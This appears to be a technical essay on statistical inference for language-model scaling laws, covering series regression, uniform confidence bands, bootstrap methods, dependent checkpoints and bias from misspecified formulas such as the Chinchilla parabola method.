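The analyst can't compute this table because it uses the true curve, but she can estimate its last column by cross-validation. She divides the runs into, say, ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them and predicts the tenth. She does this for each group in turn and averages the squared prediction errors. She then repeats the procedure for each k and keeps the k with the lowest average.

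Every average includes noise from the held-out runs, which no choice of k can remove. In the running example, the straight line's expected score is about 75 per cent above the five-term spline's, so cross-validation will almost certainly reject the line. The expected scores for four, five and six terms differ by less than half a per cent, so which of them scores lowest will depend largely on chance. This hardly matters for prediction, because the three fits are about equally accurate.

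The best k for prediction balances approximation error against sampling error, so the two are comparable in size, but the usual interval allows only for sampling error. With five terms, the spline is off by 0.00125 at 10^20 FLOP even with unlimited runs, and the standard error there is 0.0019. A nominal 95 per cent interval would therefore cover the true curve at that point only about 90 per cent of the time.

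More runs do not solve this if the analyst keeps choosing k for prediction, because both errors shrink but their ratio does not. She would do better to accept a somewhat noisier curve that has less bias, a practice called undersmoothing. Eight terms would cut the worst approximation error to 0.0004 while raising the combined error by a fifth. A smaller problem is that a standard error computed for a fixed k ignores the variation from choosing k on the same data.

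### Flexible fits to real scaling data

Published scaling studies seldom mention series regression, but several add terms to a power law in much the same way. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models on simulated faulty hardware that randomly dropped small blocks of weights from calculations. They wrote the log of the size-dependent part of the loss as a quadratic in log model size. The constant and linear terms give the usual power law, and the quadratic term lets larger models improve faster than that law predicts.

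The curvature grew with the fault rate, then levelled off. McCourt and colleagues could not estimate the floor because their models, which had at most about a billion parameters, never came near it. They fixed it at about 1.5 and report that this choice made no qualitative difference. An assumed floor that is too high can produce downward curvature by itself, but faults would more plausibly raise the true floor, which would bend the curve upward.

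*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) adds a squared-logarithm term to the Chinchilla formula for models trained away from the best split between size and data. Removing this term from a fit to 671 runs raises the sum of squared residuals from 0.0608 to 0.2726, and the typical residual from about 0.010 to 0.020. The comparison holds the other constants fixed instead of refitting them, so it probably overstates how much the term improves the fit.

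A short polynomial can also bias the estimate. In the fixed-budget method of Hoffmann and colleagues, the analyst fits a parabola to loss against log model size at each compute budget and takes its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula, so any error was approximation error. The true curve is lopsided because its two exponents differ, so the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. The method underestimated the best number of training tokens at 10^24 FLOP by 0.3 per cent when the model sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and the error rose to 5.1 per cent when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

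On data from Meta's Llama 3, fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60 per cent higher than fitting the full formula. Czech and colleagues estimated the waste at 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Most of it arose because many of the runs were not centred on the best size. The surrogate is the best approximation for a particular set of inputs, so moving the runs changes it even when the true curve stays the same. The dollar estimate depends on the full formula being right, which it may not be.

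Other studies look for bends in the curve. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the loss during a single training run follows two nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes, with an abrupt slowdown early on. A linear spline with one knot would suit such a curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power-law segments smoothly and estimates where the breaks fall. With enough segments, this can fit any smooth function of one variable, but estimating the breaks requires the difficult search that series regression avoids. This flexibility is useful because some real curves start flat, or get worse before improving again, and simple power laws can fit neither shape (*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2025).

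The most direct test of flexible curves against the Chinchilla formula uses the 240 runs from the Chinchilla replication. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the formula, a small neural network and a kernel regression to 80 per cent of the runs and tested them on the rest, over 20 random splits. The kernel regression places a smooth bump at each run it is fitted to and penalises large weights. On the test runs, the average squared error of the two flexible methods was just over half that of the formula.

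This is good evidence that the formula misses some structure, though not much. The formula's typical error was about 0.02 nats, and the losses recovered from the published plot were accurate to only about 0.01. Random splits also place test runs among the training runs, so the result applies to interpolation, not to predicting larger models. Barkeshli and colleagues found their flexible fits less accurate near the edges of the data and usually had to trim the ends of the compute range by hand.

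Extra flexibility improved predictions of benchmark scores in one study and made little difference in another. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of publicly released models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. The network also used earlier accuracies and the losses on individual tokens, so its advantage does not come only from a more flexible curve.

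In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a spline with a simple S-shaped curve in log compute for estimating the score that 98 per cent of models at a given compute fall below, rather than the average score. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two fitted almost equally well, both on the models used for fitting and on later ones, as expected when the simple shape is already nearly right. The share of later models below the estimated boundary differed from the 98 per cent target by 2.4 percentage points for the spline and 2.2 for the S-curve.

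Flexible methods can also give misleadingly narrow error bars. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used Gaussian processes, which replace a formula with assumptions about how strongly nearby points on a curve are related. They predicted held-out training curves of small language models, then fitted a straight scaling line to the observed and predicted curves together. The full set of 30 curves gave a slope of −0.056. The experiment that used the least compute, about a fifth of the full amount, gave −0.043, with a spread of only 0.002 over ten repetitions. It missed the full-data slope by more than six times that spread.

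## Building a band for the whole curve

A series fit comes with a standard error at every compute budget, so the analyst can already put an interval around any one point of the curve. A band for the whole curve has the same form,

ĝ(x) ± c σ̂(x),

where σ̂(x) is the estimated standard error at x. With c = 1.96 this is only a pointwise interval. A uniform band needs a larger c, and how much larger depends on the basis, the spacing of the runs and the range. No general table lists the right value, but a computer can simulate it in seconds.

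### Simulating the multiplier

Belloni and colleagues start from the covariance matrix of the k coefficients. Writing ê_i for the residual of run i, the analyst computes two averages over her n runs,

Q̂ = average of p(x_i)p(x_i)′ and Σ̂ = average of ê_i² p(x_i)p(x_i)′,

and combines them into Ω̂ = Q̂⁻¹Σ̂Q̂⁻¹. The estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients is Ω̂/n, and the standard error of the curve is

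σ̂(x) = √( p(x)′ Ω̂ p(x) / n ).

She then finds c in four steps:

1. Draw a vector z of k numbers from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Ω̂/n. This is one imaginary error in the coefficients.
2. At each point of a fine grid over the range, compute p(x)′z/σ̂(x), which is the resulting error in the curve, measured in standard errors.
3. Record the largest absolute value on the grid.
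4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as c.

With 10,000 draws, simulation noise moves c by only about 0.02. The analyst has to set the range first, because a longer range has more places where the curve could fall outside the band and therefore needs a larger multiplier.

The table gives multipliers for three fits to the 200 runs in the running example. The last column uses Scheffé's method, which is older and simpler. Its multiplier is the square root of the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

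| Fit | One point | Whole range | Scheffé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (k = 2) | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
| Quadratic (k = 3) | 1.96 | 2.6 | 2.80 |
| Linear spline (k = 8) | 1.96 | 3.0 | 3.94 |

These values assume the noise level is known. Because the analyst estimates it from the same 200 runs, the straight line's value should be about 2.43 rather than 2.41.

Scheffé's multiplier covers every weighted sum of the coefficients at once. The band only has to cover the sums whose weights are p(x) for some x in the range, and these weights form a single path through a k-dimensional space. For a straight line, the path includes most of the relevant directions, so the two multipliers nearly agree. With eight terms, the path misses most of them, and Scheffé's band is about a third wider than necessary. At 10^22 FLOP, the eight-term spline's band has a half-width in log loss of 0.007 for one point,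 0.010 for the whole curve and 0.014 with Scheffé's multiplier.

A developer who worries only that the loss will be higher than expected can record the largest signed value instead of the largest absolute value. For the straight line, this gives a one-sided multiplier of 2.14, compared with 1.64 at a single point.

Replacing p(x) by its derivative gives a band for the slope, which in scaling work is the local exponent. With the quadratic fit, the analyst could expect an exponent of about 0.063 ± 0.003 at 10^18 FLOP and 0.037 ± 0.003 at 10^22. A power law without a floor has the same exponent everywhere, so this band would rule it out. But the slope is harder to estimate than the curve itself. For splines, the slope's standard error can grow as k^(3/2), while the curve's grows as k^(1/2).

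### Reweighting the runs instead

The weighted bootstrap uses refits instead of imaginary errors. The analyst draws a random weight for each run from the exponential distribution with mean one. She refits the same basis functions by weighted least squares, subtracts the original curve from the new one and divides the difference by σ̂(x). The largest absolute ratio replaces the value recorded in step 3, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

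An exponential weight is never zero, so every refit uses every run. An ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the runs on average. When the study is small and the fitted curve is a spline, this can leave part of the range with no data, and the refit then has no unique solution.

Belloni and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the reweighted curves vary around the fitted curve in the same way as the fitted curve varies around the surrogate. Their proof holds even if the family is wrong, but this bootstrap, like the parametric one, doesn't account for the gap between the surrogate and the target.

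### A distribution that never settles

The usual justification for a large-sample interval is that the error, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed distribution. Here the error is a whole function,

t(x) = (ĝ(x) − g(x))/σ̂(x),

and it has no fixed distribution to approach.

Suppose the analyst uses the simplest basis, dividing the range into k equal intervals and fitting a separate constant in each. The k ratios are then independent and roughly normal, and the multiplier that covers all of them is 2.80 for ten intervals, 3.47 for a hundred and 4.05 for a thousand. It grows without limit, roughly as √(2 log k). The function t(x) also becomes more jagged as k grows, because even budgets that are close together can have unrelated errors. Splines behave similarly, though their pieces join.

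Statisticians long dealt with this by rescaling the maximum so that its distribution converges to a limit, the Gumbel extreme-value distribution. *Confidence Bands in Nonparametric Time Series Regression* (Zhao and Wu, 2008) uses a formula of this type. But convergence is slow. For ten independent ratios, the formula gives a multiplier of 3.07 when the exact value is 2.80, and even for a thousand it gives 4.10 when the exact value is 4.05.

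At each sample size, Belloni and colleagues compare t(x) with a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal) that has the same covariance. Neither has to converge to a limit as the data grow, provided the distance between them shrinks. The Gaussian approximation is reasonable because the error in the coefficients is approximately an average of n independent contributions, one per run, and such averages tend to be normal. But the standard central limit theorem assumes that k is fixed, so when k grows, the proof needs an explicit bound on how far the average is from normal.

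The bound comes from a coupling, which constructs a normal vector alongside the actual average, with the same covariance, and limits the probability that the two differ by more than a given amount. For the whole process, Belloni and colleagues use Yurinskii's version from 1978. The simulation in steps 1 to 4 draws from an estimate of this normal vector's distribution, so the simulated maximum has nearly the right distribution if the coupling is close and Ω̂ is accurate.

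One gap remains. Suppose the largest ratio in the real data and the largest ratio in the Gaussian process differ by at most 0.01. If the Gaussian maximum had half its probability packed within 0.01 of the chosen multiplier, this tiny difference could ruin the coverage. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2016), in *Anti-concentration and honest, adaptive confidence bands*, prove that such packing cannot happen. Let M be the largest absolute value of a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance one at every point. Then for every number m and every ε,

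P( |M − m| ≤ ε ) ≤ 4ε(E[M] + 1).

For the eight-term spline, M averages about 2, so a discrepancy of 0.01 can change the coverage by at most 12 percentage points. This bound is very loose, since the actual change near the 95 per cent point is no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The proof depends on how the bound behaves as k grows. E[M] increases only as √(log k), so the coverage error vanishes as long as the discrepancy shrinks faster than 1/√(log k).

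### The theorem and its conditions

Belloni and colleagues combine these parts into a theorem about the band. If its conditions hold, the probability that the band contains the entire target function over the range tends to 95 per cent. The conditions, in words, are these:

- The runs are independent draws from one population of inputs and outcomes.
- The basis functions are not close to being combinations of one another.
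- The noise has at least four finite moments, bounded over the range, and its variance does not fall to zero anywhere.
- The number of terms grows slowly enough relative to the number of runs.
- The approximation error is small beside the standard error at every x, by a margin that grows slightly with k.

The approximation error of the eight-term spline in the running example never exceeds about a sixth of the standard error, so it lowers the band's coverage by only roughly half a percentage point.

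The theorem also bounds the band's width, which for splines is of order √(k log k/n). This is the same order as the fitted curve's largest sampling error, so the band is at most a constant factor wider than necessary. Covering the whole curve instead of one point widens the band only by a factor of order √(log k).

The theorem assumes k is fixed, so neither the multiplier nor the standard error accounts for the choice of k. Chernozhukov and colleagues handle a similar problem for probability density estimates by taking the maximum over every candidate amount of smoothing as well as over every x. The analyst could do the same for splines with four to eight terms, using one set of random weights for all five fits in each round of the bootstrap. The resulting c would account for the sampling error of whichever fit she picked, but the band would be wider.

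### How many terms the runs support

Coupling the whole process in this way requires k⁵/n to shrink to zero for splines, apart from logarithmic factors. For ordinary polynomials, k⁶/n must shrink to zero instead, because their standard errors are larger at the ends of the range. The proof for the weighted bootstrap has the same requirements.

The requirement that k⁵/n vanish is severe. In the important case of a curve with smoothness s = 2, no choice of k can meet it and also make the approximation error negligible beside the standard error. The first requires k to grow more slowly than n^(1/5), and the second requires it to grow faster.

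The multiplier depends only on the largest ratio, so the Gaussian process only has to match the function's maximum, not the whole function. *Gaussian approximation of suprema of empirical processes* (2012) proves a coupling for maxima alone, which holds under weaker conditions. In a simple case with p bounded quantities, deriving the result from Yurinskii's coupling requires p to stay well below n^(1/5), while the direct coupling allows p to grow almost as fast as e^(n^(1/4)). For splines with bounded noise, the quantity that must be small falls from k⁵/n to k/n, again apart from logarithms. With only four finite moments, it is k/√n. The band theorem of Belloni and colleagues rests on this result, so the simulated multiplier has better support than the whole-process approximation.

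The table shows what the conditions would mean for two actual scaling studies, using the 245 runs recovered for the Chinchilla replication and the grid of 404 runs used in *Skaling*. It also includes k³/n, which appears in some recent work on dependent data.

| Terms k | k⁵/n, 245 runs | k⁵/n, 404 runs | k³/n, 245 runs | k³/n, 404 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
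| 5 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 134 | 81 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

A condition of this kind describes a sequence of ever larger studies. Because the proofs leave the constants unspecified, it doesn't determine how small the ratio must be in any one study, so it can't show that 404 runs justify three terms but not five. If the noise is exactly normal with a known variance, the ratios in a fixed design are exactly Gaussian for any k up to the number of distinct budgets, and the 134 in the table is irrelevant. If the noise has occasional huge outliers, a ratio of 0.08 may not be small enough.

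The logarithms make it even less sensible to read these conditions literally. One published condition for a feasible band is that k³(log n)⁶/n tends to zero. With k = 3 terms and n = 404 runs, that expression is about 3,100.

A simulation is more informative. The analyst can treat her fitted curve as the truth, generate a thousand artificial data sets by adding noise like her residuals at the same budgets, and count how often the resulting bands contain the whole curve. This tests the normal approximation and the estimated covariance at her actual sample size, but not the approximation error, because the simulated truth belongs to the fitted family.

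The number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. The Chinchilla runs vary in both model size and data, and a surface built from four functions of each has 16 terms. The available theory is also weaker for multiple inputs. *Large Sample Properties of Partitioning-Based Series Estimators* (2018) uses a sharper coupling, known as KMT, for one input. For two or more, it reports finding no suitable result in the literature and uses an improved version of Yurinskii's coupling instead.

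### Where scaling data depart from the theorem

Small studies underestimate the noise, and no coupling can fix this. A fitted curve bends towards its own data, so the residuals are smaller than the true noise. If every run has the same noise variance, the average squared residual is too small by a factor of 1 − k/n. With eight terms, this makes the standard errors about 2 per cent too small for 200 runs and about 23 per cent too small for 20. Multiplying Ω̂ by n/(n − k) removes most of this error when the noise is similar throughout, but Ω̂ is still a noisy estimate, and the simulation treats it as exact. Most scaling papers that report how many points they fit use fewer than 50 per law, so a band with eight terms would be too ambitious for many of them.

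Unequal noise is less of a worry. Suppose the standard deviation of log loss falls steadily from 0.015 at 10^18 FLOP to 0.005 at 10^22, perhaps because small models are more sensitive to tuning. A single pooled estimate would be about 0.0104. With a local basis such as a spline, a band built from that estimate would be roughly twice as wide as it should be at 10^22 and 30 per cent too narrow at 10^18. The matrix Σ̂ avoids this because it weights each part of the range by its own residuals, as long as each part has enough runs to estimate the noise there.

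The theorem also assumes random inputs, whereas researchers choose their compute budgets. This is less of a problem if the noise is independent, because the analyst can treat the budgets as fixed and estimate how much the fitted curve would vary if she repeated the same design. Gaps between budgets are a bigger problem. If all the runs use just five budgets, the data contain no direct evidence about the curve between them, so a band there depends on assuming that the curve is smooth. More seeds at the same five budgets narrow the band without testing that assumption.

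Shared recipes are more dangerous because the errors they cause don't show up in the residuals. For example, a study might train 40 seeds at each of five budgets, with one learning rate per budget. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and imperfect tuning shifts all 40 losses at a budget together, typically by 0.005. The average loss at that budget then appears to have a standard error of 0.0016, but the actual standard error is about 0.0052, more than three times as large. If the curve has five terms, it passes through all five averages, and the tuning errors become part of the estimate. A narrow band based on the apparent standard error would be correct if the target were defined as the average loss under these exact learning rates, but it would be of little use to someone who will tune the next model afresh.

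### Runs that share their noise

Researchers often save a model at several points during training and treat each checkpoint as a separate observation. Suppose the analyst's 200 losses come from ten runs with 20 checkpoints each, and any two checkpoints of the same run have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, times what it would be for independent runs. Her 200 losses contain as much information about the height of the curve as 19 independent runs, and the standard error at the centre rises from 0.0007 to 0.0023. (A checkpoint taken halfway has usually not finished its learning-rate schedule either, so its loss tends to lie above that of a model trained to that budget on purpose. That shifts the curve itself, and a better covariance matrix won't help.)

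Statisticians have extended series methods to dependent data, mostly for economic time series. Chen and Christensen show that the ratio at a single point is still approximately normal when the inputs are dependent over time, which justifies pointwise intervals but not a band. Cattaneo, Masini and Underwood (2022), in *Yurinskii's Coupling for Martingales*, obtain a band for series estimates. They require the dependence between inputs to die out over time and the number of terms to satisfy k³/n → 0, up to logarithms. An earlier coupling by Li and Liao required k⁵/n → 0. The improvement comes from measuring the distance between the actual and Gaussian vectors by the largest coordinate of their difference instead of its Euclidean length. Zhao and Wu allow even dependence that dies out very slowly, but they use kernel averages instead of a series and prove coverage only on a grid of points that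 becomes denser as the data grow.

None of this helps an analyst who has only ten runs. All three papers assume that earlier errors don't help predict later ones, but a training run that does worse than expected at its fifth checkpoint will probably also do worse than expected at its sixth.

As with branched runs, she has to treat each training history as a unit. In the covariance estimate, she adds up ê_i p(x_i) over the checkpoints in each history, multiplies the resulting vector by its own transpose, sums these matrices over histories and divides by n. In the weighted bootstrap, she draws one exponential weight per history and applies it to all of that history's checkpoints. Either change allows for any correlation within a history, as long as different histories are independent.

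The number of histories then replaces the number of runs as the sample size. Ten histories are very few for a large-sample approximation, however many checkpoints each one has. If there are fewer histories than terms, the estimated covariance matrix is singular, so some combinations of the coefficients have an estimated error of zero. With six histories and eight terms, for instance, the band would look precise in places only because there are too few independent histories.

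## What the band covers when the chosen family is wrong

When the chosen family can't match the true curve, the estimate converges to the surrogate as the number of runs grows, and a correctly built band covers the surrogate instead of the target.

In the running example, the surrogate is the line 1.01 − 0.23x. At 10^22 FLOP (x = 1), it gives a log loss of 0.78, while the true value is 0.80. The fitted line's standard error there is 0.0014 from noise alone and 0.0021 by the robust formula used for the matrix Ω̂. The uniform band's half-width is about 2.4 times the larger figure, or 0.005. The band would reach 0.80 only if the fitted line landed more than ten noise standard errors above the surrogate.

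With only ten runs, the half-width would be about 0.022, and the band would contain the true value at 10^22 FLOP more often than not. It would still rarely contain the whole true curve, because the line is also too high in the middle, where the band is narrower. With 2,000 runs, the half-width would be 0.0016 but the line would still be off by 0.02, so the extra data would make the wrong line look more certain.

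The band contains both the surrogate and the true curve near the budgets where they cross, at about 7 × 10^18 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the fitted line fell exactly on the surrogate, the band from 200 runs would contain the true curve over about a fifth of the range.

A straight line fitted to a visibly bent curve is easy to catch. Suppose instead that the analyst's formula is off by only 0.001 at 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of the loss, and that she uses the straight-line standard error there, which accounts only for noise. The table gives the coverage of her nominal 95 per cent interval at that budget.

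| Runs | Standard error | Error of the formula in standard errors | Coverage of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.0010 | 1 | 83% |
| 1,600 | 0.0005 | 2 | 48% |
| 3,600 | 0.0003 | 3 | 15% |

An analyst is unlikely to notice an error of 0.001 in a scaling-law plot. Whether the error matters depends on how narrow a band the analyst reports.

### Which results tolerate a persistent error

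Belloni and colleagues state in their abstract that their approximation for the whole estimated curve holds whether or not the approximation error vanishes. The uniform bands they mention next have different conditions, though a reader could easily assume that the same guarantee applies to them.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that when the error persists, the estimate converges to the surrogate. Theorem 4.4 approximates the gap between the estimate and the surrogate by a Gaussian process, and Theorem 4.5 shows that the weighted bootstrap reproduces that process. All three hold even if r(x) never shrinks. Together with a consistent estimate of the covariance matrix and the anti-concentration bound, they justify a band for the surrogate. For splines, this approach requires k⁵/n to go to zero, which is a severe condition. For an analyst who keeps two terms as n grows, ordinary large-sample theory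 for two coefficients is enough.

Theorem 5.6, the band theorem, is about the target. It requires the approximation error to be negligible compared with the standard error at every x, and the largest approximation error to shrink at least as fast as 1/log k as the analyst adds terms. A large error on any part of the curve violates the first condition. At 10^22 FLOP with 200 runs, the straight line's error is already about ten robust standard errors, and this ratio grows as √n.

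Adding terms usually reduces r(x), but even a long list can omit necessary terms. Belloni and colleagues give the example of a researcher who assumes that the effects of two inputs add up. However many functions of each input she includes, their sum can't match a curve in which the inputs interact. The Chinchilla formula also adds the effects of model size and data, so doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Replacing its two power terms with splines, one in log N and one in log D, would make the fit much more flexible but would still add the two effects. If larger models gain more from extra text, the approximation error would level off above zero as spline terms were added.

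In a 2014 paper, Bruce Hansen set out to treat fixed formulas and growing series in one theory of least squares. Belloni and colleagues credit him with two advances. He allows inputs without an upper bound, and he shows that the number of terms must grow more slowly when the data have fewer finite moments. The second result matters more here because log compute is bounded in any real study. It implies that a recipe that occasionally produces a very bad run supports fewer terms than a stable one. Neither result turns a band for the surrogate into a band for the target.

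### Two standard errors for one line

The figures 0.0014 and 0.0021 come from two covariance matrices. With ε for the noise in a run, Belloni and colleagues define

Ω₀ = Q⁻¹ E[ε² p(x)p(x)′] Q⁻¹ and Ω̃ = Q⁻¹ E[(ε + r(x))² p(x)p(x)′] Q⁻¹,

where Q is the average of p(x)p(x)′. The only difference is r(x). The analyst never sees ε or r(x) separately, because a residual from the fitted line contains both. The matrix she computes from squared residuals therefore estimates Ω̃.

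A fixed error of shape adds to the variance because the best line depends on which budgets the runs happen to have. If the analyst drew her 200 budgets at random, uniformly on the logarithmic scale, some draws would contain more small runs than others, and the best straight line through the true curve would shift slightly even without noise. At 10^22 FLOP this shift has a standard deviation of 0.0015. Noise contributes 0.0014, and the two combine, as independent errors do, to 0.0021.

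*Models as Approximations II* (2016) makes this split for regressions in general. One part of the sampling variability comes from the outcomes, and the other from variation in the inputs combined with misspecification. If the line were right, the second part would be zero and the two matrices would agree. They also agree under the conditions of the band theorem, where r(x) becomes too small to affect the variance.

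The robust formula is much older than series theory. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, dropped the assumption that the regression function is linear. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2011), in *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates*, state that the least-squares coefficients are approximately normal around those of the best linear predictor, with a variance that can be estimated from the squared residuals. The best linear predictor is the same as the surrogate, and *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) calls its coefficients projection parameters.

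Abadie and colleagues then ask whether the inputs should count as random at all. Their alternative target is the best line for the inputs in the sample. The point estimate is the same, but its variance is generally smaller because it excludes changes in the best line from one sample to the next. They take no general position on which target is better, but they favour the population's best line when the sample comes from a large population, and see no reason to count variation in inputs that the researcher fixed by design.

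In most scaling studies, the researchers choose the budgets. The hypothetical analyst did too, and she would use the same budgets if she repeated her experiment, so 0.0014 is the right standard error for her surrogate. An interval based on 0.0021 would cover that surrogate about 99.6 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95. A study of publicly released models is closer to a random draw because nobody planned the collection as a whole, so 0.0021 makes more sense there.

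Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, confirm that robust standard errors are accurate in large samples when inputs are random and, if anything, too large when inputs are fixed. They also find that the usual robust formula is conservative when a regression includes both kinds of input, such as fixed budgets and randomly drawn learning rates in a scaling study.

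To estimate the smaller variance, Abadie and colleagues match each observation to the one with the closest input and subtract one residual from the other. The analyst's neighbouring runs differ by about 5 per cent in compute, so their approximation errors are almost the same, and the subtraction removes nearly all of that error and leaves noise. Half the average squared difference between neighbours' residuals is about 0.00010, which is the true noise variance. The average squared residual is 0.00018, and a gap that large is a sign that the line has the wrong shape.

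Abadie and colleagues tested the two kinds of interval by simulation, using an income regression modelled on data from 194 lottery winners. In the more strongly curved of their two designs, the standard errors for fixed inputs were about 10 per cent smaller than White's. White's intervals covered the population's best line 95 per cent of the time and the sample's best line 97 per cent. The narrower fixed-input intervals covered them 91 and 94 per cent of the time, and none of these figures measures coverage of the true curve.

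An analyst who resamples faces the same choice. She can redraw whole runs, each with its own budget and loss, or keep the budgets and redraw only the residuals. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that, of the two methods, only redrawing whole observations is robust to a wrong model, and that the robust variance formula is a limiting case of this bootstrap. It also notes that the robust formula can be inefficient when the model is right. In the running example, redrawing residuals would give a standard error of about 0.0019 at 10^22 FLOP, because it treats the misfit as extra noise spread evenly over the range.

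The replication of the Chinchilla fit resampled whole runs, so its intervals are already robust in this sense. They are valid for the constants of the best-fitting Chinchilla formula, whether or not the formula is true. But for the straight line, the choice between 0.0014, 0.0019 and 0.0021 hardly matters next to an error of 0.02. To cover the true curve, the analyst has to reduce that error or widen the band by a bound on it.

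### Moving the runs moves the surrogate

Least squares balances the line's errors over the runs used in the fit, so moving the runs changes the balance. The table shows the line that the fit would approach under each of four designs, given unlimited data from the same true curve. The exponent is the slope restated as a power of compute.

| Where the runs are | Exponent | Log loss at 10^20 FLOP | Log loss at 10^22 FLOP |
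|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 10^18 to 10^22 | 0.050 | 1.010 | 0.780 |
| Same range, three quarters of them below 10^20 | 0.051 | 1.009 | 0.774 |
| Half at 10^18 and half at 10^22 | 0.050 | 1.030 | 0.800 |
| Evenly from 10^20 to 10^22 | 0.043 | 0.995 | 0.795 |
| True curve | 0.063 falling to 0.037 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The design with three quarters of its runs below 10^20 FLOP is the most realistic, because small runs take little compute. It lowers the fitted line at 10^22 by 0.006, more than the half-width of the original band. The design with runs only at the two ends is the most misleading. Its line passes exactly through the true curve at both budgets but is off by 0.03 in between, and the residuals don't reveal this error because there are no runs there.

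Teams that fit lines over different compute ranges can get different results for the same training recipe. Suppose two teams each do 200 runs, one spreading them from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and the other from 10^20 to 10^22. At 10^22 their lines will differ by about 0.015, more than seven standard errors of the difference. Each team's interval is correct for its own surrogate, but a reader who took the intervals to be about the recipe would conclude that one team had trained better models. With a quadratic fit, both teams would approach the same curve and the difference would disappear.

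The same effect may appear in real data. To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to 217 of the original runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.557 to 0.567, depending on the fitting criterion. The earlier replication, which used 240 runs and included larger budgets, estimated this exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. If the formula were exactly right, leaving out the largest runs should make the estimate noisier without shifting it in a particular direction. The gap of more than two standard errors is only suggestive, because the fits share most of their runs and differ in more than the choice of runs.

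### Formulas that are not linear in their constants

The same thing happens with formulas outside series regression, such as a power law with a floor. As runs accumulate, the estimated constants approach the values that optimise the fitting criterion for the true curve, which statisticians call pseudo-true parameters. White showed in 1982, as Abadie and colleagues describe, that maximum likelihood estimates approach the constants with the highest expected log-likelihood and are approximately normally distributed around them. For normal noise of constant size, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares.

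Pseudo-true parameters can give an accurate curve even when they correspond to nothing in the process that generated the data. Suppose the analyst adds a floor, E, to her power law. The invented curve is a quadratic in log compute and has no floor, but with E = 1.45 and a = 0.107 the formula stays within about 0.0002 of the true log loss from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The standard error at 10^22 is about ten times as large, so her interval for the curve would have close to its stated coverage throughout the range. Her interval for E would cover 1.45 just as reliably, and she might report 1.45 nats as the irreducible loss of her text even though the true curve has no such floor.

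The theory also requires the best set of constants to be unique, and scaling formulas barely meet this requirement. Czech and colleagues examined the sum of squared errors for noise-free data from a Chinchilla-type surface whose size exponent was three times its data exponent. Around the best fit, the curvature in the steepest direction was about 3.5 × 10^11 times that in the flattest. The flattest directions lay almost entirely along A and B, so large changes in them barely affect the fit. A normal approximation may therefore give poor intervals for A or B, even when the curve is well determined.

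The pseudo-true values also depend on the fitting criterion. If the invented analyst fitted her straight-line power law to the loss itself instead of its logarithm, the larger losses at small budgets would get more weight, and her line would drop from 0.780 to about 0.776 at 10^22 FLOP. Checking the 217 Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues got a floor of 1.905 by least squares on the loss, 1.893 by least squares on its logarithm and 1.827 with a Huber loss. If the formula is correct and the noise is well behaved, all three criteria estimate the same floor. The differences may be partly sampling error, since the floor had a standard error of 0.03 in the earlier replication. But an analyst who reports one of these values with a narrow interval should say which criterion produced it.

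### Parabolas at fixed compute

The fixed-budget method of Hoffmann and colleagues fits parabolas, which are three-term series in log N, where N is model size. A short calculation shows how far each parabola's minimum is from the best model size, even when the data have no noise.

Let w be the natural logarithm of model size divided by the true best size. With compute held constant, a larger model means less data, so the Chinchilla formula becomes

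L = E + P e^(−aw) + R e^(bw),

where P and R are the size and data penalties at the best split, and aP = bR. Near the minimum this is approximately

L ≈ L_min + (s/2) [w² + (b − a) w³/3],

where s is the curvature. The cubic term makes the curve lopsided unless a = b. A parabola has no cubic term, so least squares replaces w³ with the closest multiple of w. For runs spread evenly from −h to h, that is (3h²/5)w. The lowest point of the fitted parabola then lies at

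w = (a − b)h²/10.

With the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, h is 2.77 and the chosen model is about 4.6 per cent too large. Czech and colleagues found a slightly larger error of 5.1 per cent in the token count because they used 15 sizes per budget, and the end points have more weight in the fit on such a coarse grid.

The error in the estimated best model size is the same percentage at every compute budget, so the analyst recovers the right exponent for how model size should grow but the wrong constant factor. A log-log plot of best size against compute would still be straight, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

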